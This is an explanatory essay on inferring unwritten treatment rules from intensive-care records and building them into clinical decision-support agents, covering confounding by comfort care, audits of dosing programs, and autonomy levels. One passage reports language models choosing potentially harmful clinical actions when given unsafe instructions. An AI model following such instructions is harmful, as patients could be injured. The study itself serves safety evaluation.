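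Staff may also take measurements less often in some groups than in others. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare how often staff take and record measurements across demographic groups in MIMIC. If nurses check lactate less often in one group, the table will contain fewer signs of deterioration for those patients, and a program will detect fewer reasons to treat them.

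### How comfort care can reverse a pattern

The running example, in which norepinephrine falls as lactate rises, could come from a minority of patients. Say that doctors give patients in active treatment 0.20 micrograms at a lactate of 2.5 and 0.26 at a lactate of 5. If 30% of the patients with a lactate of 5 are receiving comfort care and get only 0.02, the average dose at that level is

0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.19.

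The average dose falls even though doctors raise the dose for every patient they are still trying to save. Ren and Liao call this hidden influence the "palliative confounder." They believe it explains why a program that imitated clinicians recommended less treatment as lactate rose.

That program, MedDT, predicts the clinician's next dose from the patient's earlier measurements, earlier doses, and the total reward still to come. In three audits, Ren and Liao altered patients' measurements and compared MedDT with HCT-RL, which doesn't use earlier doses as input.

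In the first audit, they added random noise to creatinine, a kidney measurement, and left blood pressure and the other circulatory measurements unchanged. They consider creatinine unimportant to these decisions, so a good program's recommendations should barely change. That assumption is debatable, because a doctor might well give less fluid to a patient whose kidneys are failing. The audit would also give a perfect score to a program that recommended the same dose for everyone.

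The second audit replaced each patient's lactate with one of 15 levels, from low to very high, throughout a 24-hour period. For each level, the researchers averaged the size of the recommended treatment, which they defined as

√(fluid² + vasopressor²).

They then calculated the rank correlation between lactate and treatment. A value of +1 means that the average treatment rose with every step up in lactate, however slightly, and −1 means that it fell with every step up.

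For the third audit, the researchers lowered mean arterial pressure in ten steps, once alone and once with heart rate and lactate rising. They expected a good program to raise the vasopressor dose more steeply in the second case, because falling pressure is more alarming when the other two are also getting worse.

| Measure | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error against clinicians' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
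| Value estimated by fitted Q-evaluation | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Reaction to creatinine noise, average of five training runs | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Extra vasopressor response when heart rate and lactate also worsen | About zero | Positive |

MedDT did better on both standard measures and worse on all three audits. The researchers also applied the trained programs to MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database. In that data, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when heart rate and lactate worsened along with blood pressure than when blood pressure fell alone, while HCT-RL recommended more.

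### How far the audits support the explanation

The audits are good evidence that a program can match clinicians' doses closely and still respond to illness in a worrying way, but much weaker evidence that comfort care is the cause or that HCT-RL's design fixes the problem.

MedDT's low error is partly due to its access to earlier doses. Nurses often leave an infusion unchanged for hours, so repeating the last dose is usually accurate. HCT-RL also differs from MedDT in that part of its training weights errors 21 times as heavily when the dose is above 0.01. This could push it toward giving treatment whether or not the data contain any comfort care. A fairer test would change one feature at a time, starting with a version of MedDT that doesn't see earlier doses.

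Ren and Liao describe MedDT as reducing the vasopressor dose as lactate rises, but their lactate audit uses the combined size of both treatments. If a program cuts fluid from 4 units to 2 and doubles vasopressor from 1 unit to 2, the combined size falls from 4.1 to 2.8. This would appear in the audit as a 31% reduction in treatment, although the patient gets twice as much vasopressor. The blood-pressure audit measures vasopressor separately, so its MIMIC-IV result is more relevant to the running example, though heart rate also changed.

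Another difficulty is that the researchers changed lactate and kept everything else as recorded. A patient with a lactate of 8 mmol/L and a normal blood pressure needs a doctor to find out why, but may not need more norepinephrine, since clinicians adjust that drug mainly to blood pressure. MedDT also received the patient's real earlier doses, so a mildly ill patient would appear to have had a very high lactate for a day with almost no treatment. Few patients in the records look like that, and those who do may well have been receiving comfort care. This is less of a problem for HCT-RL because it doesn't see the doses. Ren and Liao acknowledge that their method assumes they can vary each measurement independently.

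Some of the lactate levels may be impossible. The 15 levels run from two standard deviations below the average to five above it. If the average were 2.5 mmol/L and the standard deviation were 2, for example, the lowest level would be −1.5, unless the researchers had first transformed the values. The researchers use the response at the lowest level as the baseline for all the percentage changes.

The correlations of −0.67 and +1.00 each come from a single training run, although the researchers trained each program five times. They say the variation between runs needs further study. They did not report the lactate audit for MIMIC-IV, which in any case comes from the same Boston hospital as the older database and overlaps with it from 2008 to 2012. The pattern might not appear in a hospital that handles end-of-life care differently.

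Ren and Liao treat the guideline as correct in the audits, which they present as a safety screen. They accept that a program that passes may not improve patients' outcomes. A failed audit is a good reason to look at individual patients before deciding whether the program, the guideline or the altered data is at fault.

### Testing the explanation with code-status entries

MIMIC labels the goals of care for at least some patients, although Ren and Liao write that historical records lack these labels, which would separate comfort care from other dose reductions. The labels are in a patient's code status, which specifies the life-saving treatments staff should attempt. "Full code" means all of them, "do not resuscitate" rules out resuscitation if the heart stops, and "comfort measures only" means that staff treat symptoms and no longer try to prolong life. reprodICU's *Code Status*, a technical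 guide to intensive-care databases, lists time-stamped code-status entries in both versions of MIMIC and in two other databases.

*Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Su, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) followed 731 MIMIC-IV patients with bleeding around the brain. Of the 567 who began as full code, 146 (25.8%) later had a limit on resuscitation or breathing tubes, and 28 of those went back to full code. A researcher would therefore need each patient's status at the time of every decision, not just at the end of the stay.

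A direct test of the comfort-care explanation could go like this:

1. Label each four-hour window by whether a "comfort measures only" entry was in force.
2. Compare doses at low and high lactate in the remaining windows, among patients with similar blood pressure.
3. Retrain MedDT several times without the comfort-care windows and repeat the lactate audit.
4. Retrain it again after removing an equal number of windows from other patients who were just as ill.

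If the fall in treatment disappears in step 3 but not in step 4, comfort care is probably the cause. If it remains in both, the researchers should look for another explanation, such as the unusual combinations of lactate and earlier doses.

Only the comfort-care label is suitable for deciding which patients to exclude. In *High Mortality in Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Patients with Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders*, 67 of 712 patients had a do-not-resuscitate order when they entered intensive care. They received vasopressors and similar drugs more often than the others, probably because they were sicker. Excluding everyone with an order could therefore discard many patients in active treatment. Labels also vary between hospitals. *Ethical Concerns with Variation in Hospitals' Code Status Options* explains that a do-not-resuscitate order traditionally should affect only care during cardiac arrest,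 but that one of Stanford's options implied comfort care more broadly.

*Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* reports that full code was the default at Stanford, so a "full code" entry there may mean only that nobody had discussed code status. Other patients have no entry, and Su and colleagues excluded them. Families and doctors may also agree on comfort care hours before anyone updates the record. Researchers could allow for this delay by also removing data from the six or twelve hours before each entry and checking whether the result changes.

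The training data may contain less comfort care than the explanation requires. Ren and Liao say they followed the AI Clinician's data preparation. If they kept its exclusion of patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, the most obvious cases had already been removed. The AI Clinician's MIMIC data also ended 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. *Practice and Predictors of Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders in a Tertiary-Care Intensive Care Unit* reports that 13% of 24,790 patients in a Saudi unit had a do-not-resuscitate order, and that the median time to that decision was three days. Many decisions to limit care would therefore come too late to affect such data, although a quarter of the Saudi ones came within a day.

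The same entries could help address unequal care. Ren and Liao warn that end-of-life decisions differ between racial, ethnic and economic groups, so a program that copies decisions to withdraw treatment could undertreat some groups more than others. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*, a study by researchers at the hospital that supplies MIMIC, has already collected the timing of code-status orders for patients who died and whether they were on vasopressors at the time of death.

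### Removing suspect patients

The simplest way to check any rule is to repeat the analysis without the patients most likely to have created the pattern. If the rule disappears, it depended on those patients. For a lactate rule, they would include patients receiving comfort care and those whose high lactate came from something other than shock, such as a seizure.

In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (2011), Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues compared automated selection of pneumonia patients with a carefully checked set. The simple automated approach came close overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially shifted the estimated death rate. Narrowing the selection improved the result, though they warn that a much narrower group may have its own biases.

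One such bias comes from keeping only patients with complete records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on almost seven times as many. A researcher who drops patients with sparse data to avoid artifacts will therefore mostly drop the healthier ones. It is better to report the rule both with and without the patients who have sparse data, and to say how many were removed.

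### Comparing hospitals

A rule is less likely to be a local artifact if it also appears in hospitals with different software, staffing and payment. The comparison works best when the researcher knows in advance how the hospitals differ in the suspected cause. For example, if doctors delay dialysis until morning because no dialysis nurses work at night, the delay should appear only in hospitals without those nurses. Agreement between hospitals is weaker evidence when they share the suspected cause, such as comfort care, which exists everywhere.

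Apparent differences between hospitals can also be artifacts of how they record doses. *The impact of norepinephrine dose reporting heterogeneity on mortality prediction* explains that some hospitals report the weight of norepinephrine itself and others report the weight of the salt that contains it. A common form of the salt weighs about twice as much as the norepinephrine in it. Two hospitals might both add vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.25 micrograms, but one would record that dose as 0.25 and the other as about 0.50. Doctors at the second hospital would then appear to wait longer, and a program might infer that they have a rule against adding vasopressin early.

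### Using a change in software or staffing

Hospitals sometimes change a suspected cause themselves. Take the false rule that patients on norepinephrine need daily liver tests. Hospital A removes the test from its default orders in June, while hospital B leaves its own form alone. In this invented example, the share of norepinephrine patients who get the test changes as follows:

| | Before June | After June | Change |
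|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90% | 35% | −55 points |
| Hospital B | 88% | 84% | −4 points |

Subtracting hospital B's change allows for anything that affected both hospitals, such as a new study. The remaining fall of 51 points is probably due to the form. This assumes that testing at the two hospitals would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so it helps to check whether their testing rates moved together in earlier months. The 35% of patients who still get the test are more interesting, because somebody had to choose it for them, and a researcher can look at what they have in common.

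A change to the staff schedule can show whether doctors are acting out of habit or responding to the patient. If a unit moves its evening round from 18:00 to 21:00 and norepinephrine reductions also shift to the later time, regardless of patients' lactate levels, the round determines when doctors lower the dose.

Sharp jumps in the data can point to such causes even if nobody knows of a change. Caruana advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, because they almost always come from human, social or policy effects. For example, a patient's insurance may change at 65 even though the body changes little on that birthday. But a human effect may be just what someone looking for unwritten rules wants to find. If treatment changes abruptly at a norepinephrine dose of 0.50, doctors may share a safety limit at that dose, or the infusion pump may display a warning there.

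### Asking the people who gave the care

Clinicians can often identify an artifact in minutes. A nurse will know that the unit has no dialysis staff at night, and a pharmacist may remember a shortage. Hospital coders know which diagnoses an insurer requires. Researchers should therefore ask other staff as well as the doctors who signed the orders.

People can usually think of a plausible reason for a pattern, so it is better to show clinicians real cases, including some in which the rule was not followed, before telling them the rule. In the running example, a researcher could show a nurse the charts of ten patients with a lactate of 5, five of whom had their norepinephrine lowered, and ask what she would do for each and what else she would want to know. If she asks about the family's wishes or looks first at the blood pressure, those are the facts to add to the table.

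Doctors often struggle to recall what they considered, so it helps to ask them soon after the decision. If clinicians consistently say they would never lower norepinephrine because lactate had risen, the pattern almost certainly has another cause, however often it appears in the records. If they say they would, the researcher should ask which patients they would do it for and what would make them stop, then check their answers against the records.

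## Using inferred rules in a decision-support agent

A hospital that has found a sound unwritten rule still has to decide how its agent should use it. The harm the rule can do varies greatly with how free clinicians are to disagree with it.

### Four ways to build in a rule

An agent can include a rule as background context in its language model's instructions, use it to rank treatment options, warn a clinician whose order departs from it, or block the order. In the table, the false rule is to lower norepinephrine when lactate rises, as in the running example. The sound rule is to restrict fluid in patients who have both septic shock and heart failure, and the exception is a patient with heart failure who is badly dehydrated.

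| Form | If the rule is false | If the rule is sound but the patient is an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Background context | The agent tends to advise lower doses, and nobody can easily see why | The agent may notice the dehydration, if somebody recorded it |
| Ranking | A lower dose heads the list, where a hurried doctor may accept it | A larger volume of fluid is still on the list, further down |
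| Warning | Doctors who raise the dose get an alarm, and some back down | The doctor can give a reason and carry on |
| Hard block | The patient doesn't get the drug | The patient goes without fluid until somebody gets around the block |

Errors are hardest to trace when an inferred rule is given to the agent as background context, although this seems the mildest way to use one. The hospital can log every warning and block, but not how much one sentence among many changed a recommendation. To measure that, it would have to run the same cases with and without the sentence.

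Blocking the agent's own proposals is also much less dangerous than blocking doctors' orders, because a doctor can still order a high dose that the agent can't propose.

A rough calculation shows how sure a hospital should be that a rule is sound before using it to block doctors' orders. Take 1,000 orders for a high dose that the rule forbids. If the rule is sound, the dose is wrong for 950 of these patients and right for 50. If the rule is false, the dose is right for all 1,000. Assume that doctors who get a warning cancel 90% of the wrong orders and 30% of the right ones.

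| | Wrongly denied the dose | Wrongly given the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rule, block | 50 | 0 |
| Sound rule, warning | 15 | 95 |
| False rule, block | 1,000 | 0 |
| False rule, warning | 300 | 0 |

If the hospital is certain that the rule is sound, the block does less harm than the warning unless withholding a needed dose is more than 2.7 times as harmful as giving an unneeded one. If the hospital is only 80% sure, the block wrongly denies the dose to an average of 240 patients, while the warning wrongly denies it to 72 and lets 76 get it wrongly. The block is then better only if giving an unneeded dose is at least 2.2 times as harmful as withholding a needed one. For norepinephrine in a patient whose circulation is failing, withholding a needed dose is probably more harmful.

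The percentages for doctors' responses are invented, and real ones could make warnings look less favorable. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, a list of treatments to avoid deterred physicians from some good treatments.

### What a written reminder achieves

An experiment led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested whether safety instructions change what language models choose. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that the researchers gave 20 models unsafe clinical instructions and had them choose among harmful and safe actions. In some runs, a brief reminder encouraged the model to verify or escalate a request that conflicted with safety.

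The reminder reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, a relative drop of about 40%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The experiment produced more than 10 million outputs, but from only 601 cases, 501 of which were variants of 50 templates. In about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, the model gave more than one category of answer, and some groups included both safe and harmful choices.

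This is fairly good evidence that stating a rule explicitly changes a model's behavior but doesn't guarantee compliance. If breaking a rule even once could kill a patient, ordinary software that checks each order is more dependable than an instruction the model may not follow. The reminders were general and sound, but a false rule written with the same confidence might change the models' choices just as much.

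### Letting a value model choose among proposals

An agent can also use treatment records without ever putting a rule into words. The November 2026 paper *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* presents R-LLMC, which makes a recommendation every four hours in these steps:

1. A small language model reads the patient's current measurements as labeled text and assigns a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The researchers trained it to imitate clinicians in MIMIC.
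2. The program draws eight proposals at random from those probabilities.
3. A separate value model, trained on which patients survived, scores each proposal twice. The program sets aside proposals whose two scores differ widely, unless all of them do.
4. The program recommends the remaining proposal with the highest value.
5. Another language model writes an explanation, which can't affect the choice.

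The imitation step is meant to keep recommendations close to normal practice, but drawing several proposals weakens that protection. If the value model ranks all the treatments and none has widely differing scores, the probability of recommending treatment a is

F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸,

where F(a) is the imitation model's total probability for a and everything ranked below it, and F⁻(a) leaves out a itself. Say the imitation model gives a low dose 60%, a medium dose 30% and a high dose 10%, and the value model prefers higher doses. The system then recommends the high dose 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸) and the low dose less than 2% of the time. A dose with a probability of 1% could come up in nearly 8% of recommendations. A treatment that clinicians usually avoid can therefore become common if the value model overrates it, as such models tend to do with rare treatments.

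On 500 held-out patients, the researchers estimated the system's value at 0.881 and the clinicians' at 0.667, on a scale where survival scores 1 and death −1. The difference of 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300) is suspiciously large. Ignoring discounting, it would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, when only 15 per 100 died. The effective sample size was 1.9 patients, and the researchers caution that their values are not estimates of changes in mortality.

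An evaluation at a Beijing hospital used the same language model with a refitted value model, and the system chose only the vasopressor level. The difference among the 571 patients was 0.058 (−0.043 to 0.172), which is compatible with no benefit.

When the researchers replaced the language model with an ordinary neural network that imitated clinicians from the same measurements, the estimated value was 0.880, so the language model did not account for the gain. The language model's advantage is that doctors can read its inputs and outputs. In one example, the system recommends continuing a large volume of fluid for a patient with stable blood pressure, normal lactate and a lot of accumulated fluid, and the researchers show how a reviewer could reduce the volume. They did not test the system with clinicians or on current patients, and it did not read clinical notes, where many exceptions appear.

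### Agents that propose rules

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that uses language models to write explicit rules. One model proposes rules in a fixed format, such as "heart rate divided by mean arterial pressure is at least 1.5." It receives variable names and summary statistics, but no patient records.

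A program then tests each rule on patient data. It drops any rule that scores below 0.60 by itself, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and any that picks out nearly the same patients as a rule already kept. A language model accepts or rejects each remaining rule based on whether it is clinically plausible. Finally, another agent combines up to six rules into a checklist, worth one point each.

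The checklists scored 0.71 on average across eight prediction tasks, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.68 for FasterRisk, an earlier method for building short scores. A language model without the data checks and feedback scored 0.59, so testing against records improved the results a great deal.

The task closest to an unwritten treatment rule was predicting which intensive-care patients would start a vasopressor, and the checklists scored 0.76 on it. One checklist gives a point each for mechanical ventilation, the heart-rate ratio above, high blood urea and a high white cell count, and treats two points as high risk. It predicts what clinicians will do, so an agent that used it to decide who should get a vasopressor would be recommending what clinicians usually do.

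Eighteen clinicians compared four AgentScore checklists with FasterRisk checklists and preferred to deploy the AgentScore version in 81% of comparisons. The researchers had told them to assume that both predicted equally well, so they were judging format and usability. The study did not measure bedside performance or patient outcomes.

### Would a plausibility check reject an unwritten rule?

AgentScore uses a plausibility prompt to check whether the direction of risk makes clinical sense, whether the thresholds are reasonable, and whether clinicians could understand the rule and act on it at the bedside. This check would probably catch the rule that asthma protects patients with pneumonia, but it could also reject a sound rule that contradicts the textbooks.

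Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues removed several parts of their system to measure what each contributed, but they did not test the plausibility check this way or report how many rules it rejected. They describe rule discovery as "knowledge-bounded" because the system can miss relationships that the language model doesn't propose. The system therefore favors familiar ideas both when it proposes rules and when it checks them.

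Many unwritten rules would pass the check, because a rule missing from guidelines may appear in textbooks, case reports or online discussions that a language model was trained on. Fluid restriction in heart failure is an example. The check is more likely to reject customs of a single specialty and rules that seem backward until someone explains them.

Rejecting unfamiliar rules doesn't necessarily improve the ones that remain. If 40 unfamiliar candidates include 10 sound rules and 30 artifacts, and the check rejects 80% of each group because they are unfamiliar, 2 sound rules and 6 artifacts remain. The share of sound rules is still one in four. The check can also pass an artifact that sounds plausible. For example, the claim that women need lower vasopressor doses sounds reasonable because women weigh less on average, but doctors already adjust these doses for weight.

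It would be better to use the check to sort rules. A rule with strong support in the data but a low plausibility rating should go to clinicians, along with the model's explanation for the rating. Researchers could also test the check on a mix of known artifacts and rules that guidelines adopted after the model's training ended. In the French diabetes records, for example, physicians were combining three oral drugs before the guideline accepted the practice.

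### How well agents handle records and implied requests

An agent can also misapply a sound rule because it retrieves the wrong facts or misinterprets the physician's request. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on PhysAssistBench, a set of 324 simulated sessions built from MIMIC records. In each session, a physician makes four linked requests. The model can search the record, question a simulated patient and enter orders. Another language model grades its answers against a list of criteria.

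The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.7, met at least 75% of the criteria on 52.5% of individual requests in English. It did so on all four requests in 8.0% of sessions, close to the 7.6% (0.525⁴) expected if failures were independent. With a threshold of 60%, it succeeded on all four requests in 23.5% of sessions.

Du and colleagues also rewrote the physicians' requests to be fully explicit. Compared with these versions, the original wording lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points when the physician left out the verb, 2.8 when a pronoun or similar phrase referred to something earlier, and 5.3 when a phrase such as "given all this" stood for the whole case. These losses are modest, but physicians rely most on shared, unstated knowledge in the last kind of request. Leaving out the verb was a particular problem in requests to change the record. It was hard to tell whether the physician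 wanted to place an order or check one, so an agent should ask before acting on such a request.

The model scored 26.4 points lower when it had to interview the patient than when it needed only the record. This matters for inferred rules because the patient may be the only person who knows about some exceptions, such as a symptom or a refusal.

*CLINENV* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines longer cases, using 3,509 hospital admissions from MIMIC. At each stage, a model queries simulated sources for the patient, nurse, laboratory and medical history, then commits to diagnoses, drugs or procedures. The best of seven models, GPT-5.4, scored 0.31 out of 1 for agreement with the recorded decisions. It scored 0.51 on diagnosis and 0.17 on management (drugs and procedures).

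More information did not seem to help much. GPT-5.4's management score fell from 0.21 at the first such stage to below 0.03 by the fourth, while its questions rose from about four per stage to more than fifty. Models usually chose the right kind of drug decision, such as starting or stopping a drug, but rarely the right drug. Lu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main constraint. Missing unwritten rules could be part of the explanation, because diagnoses follow shared definitions while the choice between similar drugs often depends on local custom.

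The scoring makes this hard to settle because ClinEnv measures agreement with what the hospital did. A reasonable alternative can count as an error, and an agent that had learned the hospital's default order sets could gain points for copying them. The program also gives the model the number of decisions of each type to submit, so the model never has to decide whether not to act, which is the subject of many unwritten rules.

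Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. But better models would not fix the scoring problem, and a higher score on ClinEnv could mean either better judgment or closer imitation.

### From a candidate to a rule in use

A hospital should take an inferred rule through six steps before an agent uses it. The example is the rule about fluid in heart failure.

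1. Put the rule into a sentence that a clinician could dispute, such as "In septic shock with heart failure, give fluid 500 mL at a time and check the patient's breathing before giving more." Nobody can review a weight in a neural network this way.
2. Attach its source and its limits. These include the hospitals and dates, the number of decisions in which clinicians had a real choice, the known exceptions, and a date for review.
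3. After checking for artifacts, have clinicians judge real cases, including some in which colleagues broke the rule. Ask whether the rule protects patients, since a reviewer may recognize a common habit without thinking it wise.
4. Test the rule at hospitals with different staffing, software and customs.
5. Run it silently on current records, with the output hidden from the treating team.
6. Compare care with and without the rule in a randomized trial.

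The silent run shows whether the rule works with live data, when results arrive late and notes are unfinished. It also gives an upper limit on the rate of dangerous results. If the rule applies n times and reviewers find none, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3/n, or 1% after 300 cases. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases, or 29 years in a unit where the rule applies twice a week. Hospitals would have to pool their results, or keep the rule in a form that doctors can easily override.

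A silent run, in which doctors don't see the agent's advice, can't show how they would respond to it, so it can't replace a trial. The trial should test the rule in the form the hospital intends to use, because a rule that helps as a note beside the patient's results might do harm as an alarm. It should also randomize whole units or clinicians rather than individual patients, since a doctor who learns the rule with one patient will probably apply it to the next.

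### Matching authority to evidence

Some uses of an inferred rule need less evidence than others. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy, from A0 to A4. Each level applies to a single task within a workflow, so one agent could prepare fluid orders for approval but only provide information about steroids. The last column below is a suggestion for applying this scheme to inferred rules.

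| Level | What the agent does | Evidence an inferred rule should have |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows what clinicians usually do, with the counts | The pattern survives checks against artifacts |
| A1, advisory decision support | Ranks options or warns | Clinicians endorse the rule and its exceptions, and it holds at other hospitals |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an order that a clinician must authorize | A silent run on current patients finds few errors, none of them dangerous |
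| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, without approval for each case | A randomized trial shows benefit, and staff monitor the results |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts as it goes | Trials cover the way the agent changes its rules, as well as the rules themselves |

The step from A1 to A2 matters because at A2 the agent produces an order that the hospital's systems can carry out. Liu and Liu require the authorization at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. For the authorization to be informed, the doctor needs to see the inferred rule behind the order, where the rule came from and when it doesn't apply. A doctor who signs every prepared order without reading it has in effect moved the agent to A3.

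A hard block that doctors can't override doesn't fit neatly into the scheme, because the agent doesn't carry out an order. But the block withholds treatment without anyone approving that decision for the patient, so it should require at least the evidence required for A3.

Liu and Liu also propose controls that withhold, downgrade or suspend an agent's actions when the conditions supporting them fail. For example, if a hospital changes how it records norepinephrine doses, every rule with a dose threshold should drop to A0 until someone checks it. The scheme still needs independent evaluation, and Liu and Liu note that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

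### When agents shape the records

Once an agent influences treatment, its advice affects the records from which later agents learn. Suppose doctors give treatment A to 600 of 1,000 patients and treatment B to the other 400, and the two work equally well. An agent learns that A is more common and ranks it first. If doctors accept the suggestion for half of the patients who would have received B, the next 1,000 records contain 800 patients on A and 200 on B. If doctors adopt the new pattern as their own and the hospital retrains the agent each round, the same acceptance rate leaves 100 patients on B in the next round and 50 in the one after. Giving A now looks like a nearly universal rule, although nobody has learned anything new about whether it works better.

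A hard block has the same effect immediately. It keeps every example of the forbidden treatment out of the records, so a constraint-inference program trained on them could infer the hospital's own software setting as a rule and report strong support for it.

Notes can mislead later programs in the same way. R-LLMC writes its explanation after choosing the treatment. If a doctor pasted that explanation into the chart, a program searching notes for clinicians' reasons would find a reason that no clinician had. Outcomes can mislead too. If a warning works well, more of the patients it covers will survive, and a later program could infer that they were at low risk all along, as happened with pneumonia patients who had asthma.

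Training only on records from before the agent was deployed would avoid these problems, but such records go out of date. If records lost half their weight every four months, as in Chen and colleagues' order recommender, a two-year-old record would keep only 1/64 of its original weight.

Hospitals should therefore record whether the agent gave advice for each decision, what it recommended, which rule and version it used, and what the doctor did. For a sample of decisions, doctors could enter their plan before seeing the advice. Where nobody knows which option is better, the hospital could turn the advice off at random and use those decisions to check whether a rule still reflects clinicians' own judgment. Doctors will carry over some habits from cases where they had advice, so it would be better to turn it off for whole units than for single decisions.
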